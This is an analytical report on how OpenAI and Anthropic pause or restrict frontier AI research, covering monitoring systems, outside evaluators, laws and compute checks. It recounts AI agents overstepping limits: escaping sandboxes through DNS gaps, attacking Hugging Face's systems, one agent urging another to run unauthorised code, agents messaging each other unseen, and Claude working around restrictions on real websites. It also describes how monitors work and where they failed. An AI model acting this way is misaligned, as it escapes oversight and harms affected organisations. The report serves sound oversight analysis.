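OpenAI's most precise stopping rule came out of the August work. Before the incident, the company mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system covers all training and evaluation runs with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools.

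The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the staff it pages have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything dangerous has happened.

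If both steps take the full time, an hour can pass between detection and the pause. That is much faster than in July, when agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for eight days, but still slow compared with the agents. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, although the figure varies widely. This extra computing gives a company a reason to narrow the monitoring after memory of the incident fades, and the rule itself does not prevent that.

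"Conclusively" is the most important word in the rule and the hardest to enforce. An engineer paged at night, with an expensive run at stake, may treat a plausible innocent explanation as conclusive. If OpenAI disclosed the records, an outsider could test for this by comparing the alerts staff dismissed as false with what later investigation found.

### The second pause, in September

On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering. DNS is the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Bloomberg report, says the model also connected to an outside company's chatbot.

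OpenAI paused the training of its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, linked the pause to those incidents, but OpenAI's incident report linked it to the separate escape of September 20.

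The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and expected that it would have to pause again as AI developed. The promise contains no test that someone else could apply. Training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on October 1, six days after the announcement, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, which carries a Reuters report. (Reuters dates the escape to September 2, probably a slip for September 20.)

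OpenAI took stronger precautions when it restarted than it had in July, when it patched one known fault and carried on. It trained its frontier models without internet access and planned to keep doing so until it judged its safeguards sufficient. It also used large amounts of computing power to have its own agents attack the boundaries of the training environment. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found a weakness in almost every one of these services that gave them a limited route to the internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and informed its suppliers.

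OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, also described agents escaping from hardened virtual machines and communicating between tasks that should have been isolated. Training had been running for three weeks by then, so outsiders could assess this account only weeks after the decision it explained. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

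On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation (a safety case) before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The October restart was an obvious occasion to try this, but OpenAI's October account concentrates on containment, which is only one part of a safety case. Keeping a model off the internet does not show that its goals are sound or that it will report honestly on the experiments it runs inside the sandbox.

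What happened to OpenAI's largest planned run is still unclear. Reuters and Bloomberg reported in October that frontier training had resumed, but did not identify the run OpenAI had held back since August. OpenAI may have started it, split it into smaller runs or dropped it. A company that announces a hold on a specific run should also announce when the hold ends. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its own condition.

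### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic disclosed its finding in the prospectus for its public share offering, and Zinner traces the change through three versions. The first, filed on October 26, said, "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." It also warned that Anthropic might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, the company added that it had previously failed to recognise one in time. The amended prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the automated research threshold.

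On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic filed a second amendment, removing the sentence about current models. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than the performance of existing ones.

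These statements are compatible. The first amendment was a forecast about the near future, and by November 10 Anthropic thought the forecast had come true. That finding was based on the expected pace of progress across many models. The system card covers only Mythos 5.2, which did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

METR's index figures show how this can happen. The recent trend was about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before, so doubling would require 30. If Anthropic expected its next models to raise the trend to 31, it could meet that part of the test based on the forecast, even though every existing model fell short. Anthropic has not published its actual forecast, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Zinner observes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration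 or its expected timing.

Relying on a forecast lets Anthropic act early, but it gives outsiders less to examine. They could compare a claim about Mythos 5.2 with the model's test results, but a claim about unbuilt models depends on private projections. Anthropic could also have delayed the finding by choosing a more cautious forecast, and outsiders could not easily have shown that forecast to be wrong.

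### What the finding required

The finding triggered Anthropic's plan for automated research, which includes comprehensive logging of AI development and systematic alignment assessments. According to the prospectus, a reason for the logging is that as Claude does more of the work, Anthropic may "lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people struggle to understand or control them. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" of the finding and would publish further reports.

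The plan does not require a halt, and Anthropic did not announce one. Its policy requires a delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models are demonstrably careful. Neither condition is likely to have applied in November, which would have left a delay to Anthropic's own judgement. OpenAI had automated much of its own research and was training powerful new models, so Anthropic would have struggled to show clear evidence of a lead. OpenAI's repeated containment failures also made it hard to argue that every close competitor had strong safety measures.

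At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, but the pause does not stop models inside the company from doing research.

By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A member of the public would have had to compare successive versions of a long financial document to notice it. Companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about significant risks, so the share sale may have made the determination public sooner than the safety policy would have.

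The sale also complicated the message. People worried about losing control of AI would say that a company has crossed a warning line if it expects its progress to double, but investors may see the same expectation as a reason to buy. Nothing suggests that Anthropic invented the finding to attract investors, and the wording was cautious. But a threshold is a weak deterrent if crossing it makes a company look more valuable and doesn't require it to stop.

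### The response from critics

The Financial Times reported the finding on November 18, the day before trading in Anthropic's shares began, and said the company had activated part of its safety policy. The same day, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and calling for limits on the company's political influence. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article, lists the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf among the signatories. Nobel laureates and Fields medallists also signed.

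Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of being the worst offender in taking risks with self-improving AI. He argued that its leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is the company's competitive advantage. Mowshowitz found much the same message in the public prospectus, so the pitch to investors is less secret than Tegmark implied. Anthropic has long argued roughly that the technology is dangerous and that it must lead in building it, and a company can sincerely believe both. Tegmark objects that this belief conveniently permits everything the company wants to do.

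The institute objected to Anthropic's goal, so perfect compliance with the policy would not have satisfied the institute. Zinner's criticism is narrower and harder for Anthropic to dismiss. Even someone who accepts the goal needs to know why the company thinks the threshold has been met, and the public does not have enough of the evidence to judge that conclusion.

### Anthropic's October suspension

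Anthropic had been much readier to halt something a month before the finding, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended the access even though it considered the impact minimal.

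The suspension covered one dangerous condition, live internet access, in all evaluations, so researchers could not avoid it by switching models. But most of the research loop could continue, because agents can write code and run many experiments without live internet access.

### How far the cases generalise

The table compares OpenAI's stops in training and model use with Anthropic's November finding.

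| Case | Kind of trigger | What stopped | For how long | Basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Incident | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by workload | A security review of each workload |
| OpenAI, Astra, August | Capability | Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Varied by workload | Meeting those controls |
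| OpenAI, latest models, August | Mainly incident, on the dates | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest run, August | Incident and capability | One planned reinforcement learning run | At least until August 18; end unclear | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Incident | Training of the latest models | About six days | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
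| Anthropic, November | Progress rate | No halt announced | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In the Astra case, OpenAI restricted the model because of evaluation results, before it had harmed anyone, so companies do not always ignore thresholds until an incident occurs. Anthropic's finding is a poor test of whether a company will obey a halting rule, because its policy probably did not require a halt in those circumstances. The finding shows that the rule was weak, but not what Anthropic would do under a stronger one.

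The stops were also short or partial. A company that accepts a two-week delay in training might not accept a six-month one, especially if a competitor were about to overtake it. OpenAI restricted Astra but, as Techkoll noted, had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the Critical rating delayed the model's release by months at most. The release does not mean that OpenAI abandoned its safeguards.

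These are also only the cases that became public. Hugging Face had announced the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic's finding appeared in a document that investors were bound to read. If a company crossed a threshold for automated research and no victim or share sale brought it to light, the public might learn of it only from the next scheduled report. The company might not know either, since OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for more than two months before the company's leaders understood what was happening.

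## Outside review and legal enforcement

To confirm that a company had kept its halting rule, an outsider would have to check that it judged the threshold correctly, that it took the action it had promised, and that the work really stopped. Most outside reviews in 2026 dealt with the first of these. Anthropic also promises a regular audit of whether it follows its own procedures, and California law now makes some broken promises punishable. But for the pauses of August and September 2026, the public has little evidence that the work stopped beyond OpenAI's own statements.

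### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, which had also read non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. For a separate review in March, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

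Besides criticizing the weak staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Later events supported this objection. When Anthropic declared its threshold met in November, it cited the pace of progress, not full automation.

METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk but had not shown it. METR's finding would have been grounds for a halt under a rule that allowed research to continue only after a company had demonstrated safety, but it was not under Anthropic's policy. The review may still have improved the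 report, because METR wrote a second version to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

METR had much better access for its review of the August report. It read the private version and saw extensive internal data, because it was already investigating how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which should be reached before models become dangerous.

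METR published that review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. The next day Cotra, who had seen only the public evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the test left out the comparison with progress made without AI's help. METR's central figures fall short on that part of the test. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later.

METR reviewed another part of the August report under much tighter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Their disclosure of the veto makes the review more trustworthy, but a company with a veto could prevent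 the public from learning that an unfavourable review existed.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR's assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research is the most thorough outside review so far, and also the hardest to check. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa, and it got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

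METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. The bottlenecks bear directly on Anthropic's threshold, which requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded no observed bottleneck would prevent this, but the public cannot examine METR's analysis.

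Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them as protecting business secrets and keeping rivals from learning how to accelerate their own research. This is a serious argument, because if the danger is that AI research may move too fast, publishing ways to speed it up could make that danger worse. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and McCandlish is both a co-founder of the company and the officer who interprets its safety policy.

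An evaluator could also give sensitive evidence privately to someone with the authority to act on it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then compare the public conclusions with the private evidence, though they would need technical help to judge a disputed estimate of algorithmic progress.

Outside reviews don't always require heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. The speed of a company's research may be a more valuable secret than the weaknesses in its monitoring. If so, outsiders will find it harder to check a trigger based on the rate of progress than one based on incidents or missing safeguards.

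METR also disclosed pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator can have a reason to soften its criticism even if it takes no money from the companies it reviews.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

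Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers models that Anthropic believes have crossed the automated research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the executives cannot prevent that finding by themselves.

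Anthropic did not think it had crossed the threshold in August, so it did not have to commission METR's review of that month's report. According to Mowshowitz, the trust could have required an outside review anyway but had not. He thought the trust should at least ask for one next time.

The rules for compulsory reviews are fairly strong. Anthropic must consult its board on the choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval. The reviewer receives the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days on the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions were justified. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

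The main weakness of the outside review is that comments can arrive a month after the decision to continue. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and the chief executive and the officer have normally approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report, and may eventually require this. A review completed before approval would be far more useful for halting research, because the company could make continued work conditional on the review.

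The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should test these rules. The review rule, like Appendix A, refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that its November forecast about the overall pace does not trigger it. In its plan for automated research, Anthropic promises a review by at least one disinterested outside expert, but a footnote describes that part of the policy as a summary of commitments made elsewhere. Refusing a review on these grounds would be hard to defend publicly, but the wording could be read to allow it.

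Anthropic must also hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. An auditor could check the dates of Risk Reports, the briefings to the trust and the approvals required when marginal risk plays a major role. The policy limits the audit to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the auditor would not decide whether Anthropic had judged a threshold correctly. It is unclear whether the audit would cover a failure to delay development when Appendix A required a delay. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

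### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also corrupt its successor before either was released. The risk depends, too, on how the company uses and monitors a model, which an evaluator cannot learn from the model alone. These limits matter especially for automated research, which takes place before release and may rely on models that the company never releases.

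On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese-language article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights.

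Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic, the public or a government responds. Evaluators also need skill to use their access well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who stressed the evaluators' expertise and the need for tests that others can repeat.

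In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes narrower access. Four organisations will each examine an agreed subject, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish something it learned by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo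 can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee can therefore see evidence that has not passed through OpenAI's leadership, which could partly offset its dependence on internal reports.

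However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For automated research, this is the most damaging restriction in any of these agreements, because OpenAI could run its entire research loop on an unreleased model, and if Transluce found a problem with that model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Of the other two organisations, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed limits. It will have access to samples of the model at different stages and to monitoring records. OpenAI has not said that this is the large run it put on hold in August. If it is the same run, METR may be able to establish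 when it resumed and what OpenAI had learned by then.

None of the four has been asked to judge whether OpenAI has reached its threshold for AI self-improvement. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

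The Slack restriction matters because an evaluator who could read ordinary staff conversations might have learned of the agents' message board before OpenAI's leaders did. An evaluator who saw only selected documents would probably have missed it.

| Review | What the evaluator can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic | The internal Risk Report | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
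| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews | It could decline requests and redact non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | It can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed models, training records and staff | It can seek redactions and refuse to confirm what employees said |
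| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | It approves staff and access, can seek redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can decline to renew one. Companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company could keep that general pledge while replacing an evaluator it found inconvenient.

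### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) makes a developer's safety framework partly enforceable. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after its passage, closely follows the California law.

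The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | It gives the full text to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if needed |
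| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Must it report on internal use? | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Yes, on similar terms | Mainly in reports on models it places on the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
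| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The European Commission could impose fines from August 2, 2026 |

In California, developers send summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The state could learn from these summaries that a company had handed its research to a dangerous model only if the company's own assessment had reached that conclusion. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents on the law's list involve physical harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured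 nobody, would probably count only if it met that narrower description.

### Whether a law can compel a halt

None of these laws expressly allows a regulator to order a developer to stop its internal research. They contain no equivalent of the clinical hold, which lets the FDA suspend a drug trial because evidence is missing.

The European code comes closest to requiring a halt. Its signatories agree to proceed with developing or using a model only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. A company that found the risk from its research agents unacceptable would therefore have to reduce it before continuing, but the company makes that determination itself. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. However, the AI Act generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches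 the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a research loop that runs on unreleased models.

California could penalize a company under SB 53 for failing to halt if the company had promised a halt in its framework, so it matters which document counts as the framework. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the strongest halting language appears outside the document written to satisfy the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy's duty to delay might not violate California law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an explicit condition for halting development, but its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not.

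SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A company that announced a pause but secretly continued the research might be liable even if no framework had required the pause. But a company can lawfully weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

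California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. It equals about 20 minutes of OpenAI's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $800 million at the same pace, which might influence a decision to delay a training run. California's law may have more effect through its protection for whistleblowers. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general. Without such reports, the state would have little chance of discovering that a company had ignored an internal rule.

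### Accusations and the California suit

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, the level at which the framework requires protections against a misaligned model. OpenAI replied that those protections applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

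Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, so the accusation had no legal force by itself. But the dispute shows that enforceable frameworks give companies a perverse incentive to use vague wording, because they can defend themselves with the more convenient reading. The same problem could arise over OpenAI's duty to "halt further development", which might cover a single model's training or the whole research loop.

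On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation concerns harm to another company, not whether OpenAI had automated too much of its research.

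The case could still produce evidence about how OpenAI decides to stop and restart. If it goes forward, the state could demand the internal messages and logs about the premature restart in July. Embedded evaluators have no right to see those records. A court can also order a defendant to stop unlawful conduct. An order not to run agents without particular safeguards would be the closest thing to a compulsory halt now available in the United States, but it could take years and would probably cover only the practices at issue in the suit.

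### Checking that the computers stopped

No outsider has publicly confirmed what happened to the computing power set aside for OpenAI's paused runs. OpenAI's figures on the Astra restrictions suggest that it was still used, since researchers largely switched to other models. No outsider has checked how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, either. METR planned to examine this during its acceleration assessment, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

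The monitoring meant to trigger a pause is also only partly verified. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used up to July 21 to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not confirmed the fixes.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how a company has used its chips. Chips used for large training runs would occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a detailed record of each run, including its data and code. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and have the developer account for the snapshots. They could test whether the records were genuine by repeating short stretches of the training. The scheme also requires someone to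 track where the chips are, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on machines the inspectors did not know about.

The inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a company secretly continued a paused run on 1% of its chips, and each of those chips held a snapshot that would expose it. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, the chance of missing the run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

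They would have a 95% chance of finding it. With 100 chips, the chance would be only about 63%.

Shavit designed the method for large training runs, and a research loop is harder to police. Its agents may run thousands of small experiments, each too short to leave a clear trace. The inspectors would also need a rule defining which work had to stop. If a company could lawfully move its agents to an older model, the snapshots would show chips in use but no violation.

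An embedded evaluator could make a simpler check now by comparing electricity use with records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. This would show whether machines the company reported as idle were working, and the evaluator could then inspect a sample of the jobs. The check would still depend on the company giving access to complete records and on its AI agents being unable to alter them.

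## Arguments over where a trigger should lie and whom it should bind

Outside checks can show at most that a company kept its rule. They are of little use if the rule takes effect too late, or if it stops one careful company while its rivals carry on. Critics and company leaders argued about both problems throughout 2026, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic were each discussing limits that several developers would share.

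### Whether OpenAI's threshold comes too late

OpenAI's policy calls for a halt if a model has driven progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". A critic argued in May 2026 that this threshold would apply too late, that nobody could measure it, and that OpenAI should not judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

The complaint about lateness rests on a simple calculation. Suppose "several" means six, and the pace jumps at once from normal to five times normal and stays there. Before the halt, OpenAI would make

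6 × 5 = 30 months

of progress at the 2024 pace. The critic called this roughly three years, but it is two and a half. The assumption of a sudden jump makes a bigger difference than the rounding, and it favours OpenAI. If the pace instead climbed steadily to five times normal over six months, it would average three times normal on the way up. That would add another 18 months of progress, for a total of four years.

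OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", might apply sooner than this lagging one. But it would also be a late warning, even if OpenAI had a test for it, because such a model would already outdo the best human researchers.

The complaint about measurement is weaker than it looks. The critic cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that even a fivefold acceleration could go undetected in so wide a range. But dividing the whole range by five gives 0.9 to 2.9 months, which does not overlap with the original, while dividing it by two gives 2.3 to 7.2 months, which does. On these figures, OpenAI's fivefold threshold is easier to detect than Anthropic's doubling. This is probably the best argument for the fivefold threshold, though waiting for it would allow years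 of extra progress. The critic is still partly right, because the estimate draws on years of data about one stage of training, and a few months of data on all the stages would be much noisier.

OpenAI has no good answer to the complaint that it judges itself. Its GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biological risks, cyber risks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement. The embedded assessors who came later do not judge the self-improvement threshold either.

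### How far models advance between reports

Anthropic's lower threshold has a different problem with delay, because the company publishes its Risk Reports only every three to six months. In Anthropic's example, effective scale grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at twice the pace. The table shows how much it would grow between checks.

| Time between checks | Normal pace | Twice the pace | Five times the pace |
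|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold | 243-fold |

When progress is twice as fast, a report every three months covers as much of it as a report every six months does at the normal pace. The sixfold safety margin that Anthropic aimed for until October 2024 would last almost ten months at the normal pace but less than five at twice that pace, so a company could use it up before its next six-monthly report.

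Outside review takes even longer. METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the date on which it judged Anthropic's models. At the doubled pace, effective scale would grow almost fourfold in that time.

Anthropic also tests models between reports, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research. That limit is short enough to be useful, but it starts only once Anthropic has determined that the model is riskier, so it does not help if nobody has checked. A company could avoid this by scheduling checks according to progress, for instance each time effective scale doubles, so that they become more frequent as progress speeds up.

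### Alternative thresholds

The May critic wants OpenAI to halt when METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, reaches two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The critic concedes the number is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete limit that an independent body applies.

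Measurement error would have little effect on when a fixed limit of this kind triggered a halt. A consistent error in METR's human times could make its horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, as the critic assumes, this would move the halt by only about four months. Assembling the tasks would be a bigger problem, because METR needs people to attempt each one first. Having three people attempt each of 30 two-month tasks would take 15 years of labour.

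Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, proposes a trigger based on software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and tools but not extra chips. The note considers an AI very dangerous if it could triple a company's software progress compared with 2020 to 2023, which would probably mean automating more than three quarters of the company's research tasks. It recommends pausing earlier, when software progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the cause, unless the company has strong protective measures. These include security that can withstand a well-resourced state, monitoring that can stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and a third party that must approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

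In Anthropic's example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress is equivalent to Anthropic's standard of doubling the overall pace. If computing power grows threefold in a year as usual and algorithms make three years' progress, effective scale grows 3 × 27 = 81-fold, which is two years' normal growth. Forethought would pause when algorithms made two years' progress in one. Effective scale would then grow 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or a year and a half's normal growth, so Forethought's pause would come well before Anthropic's threshold.

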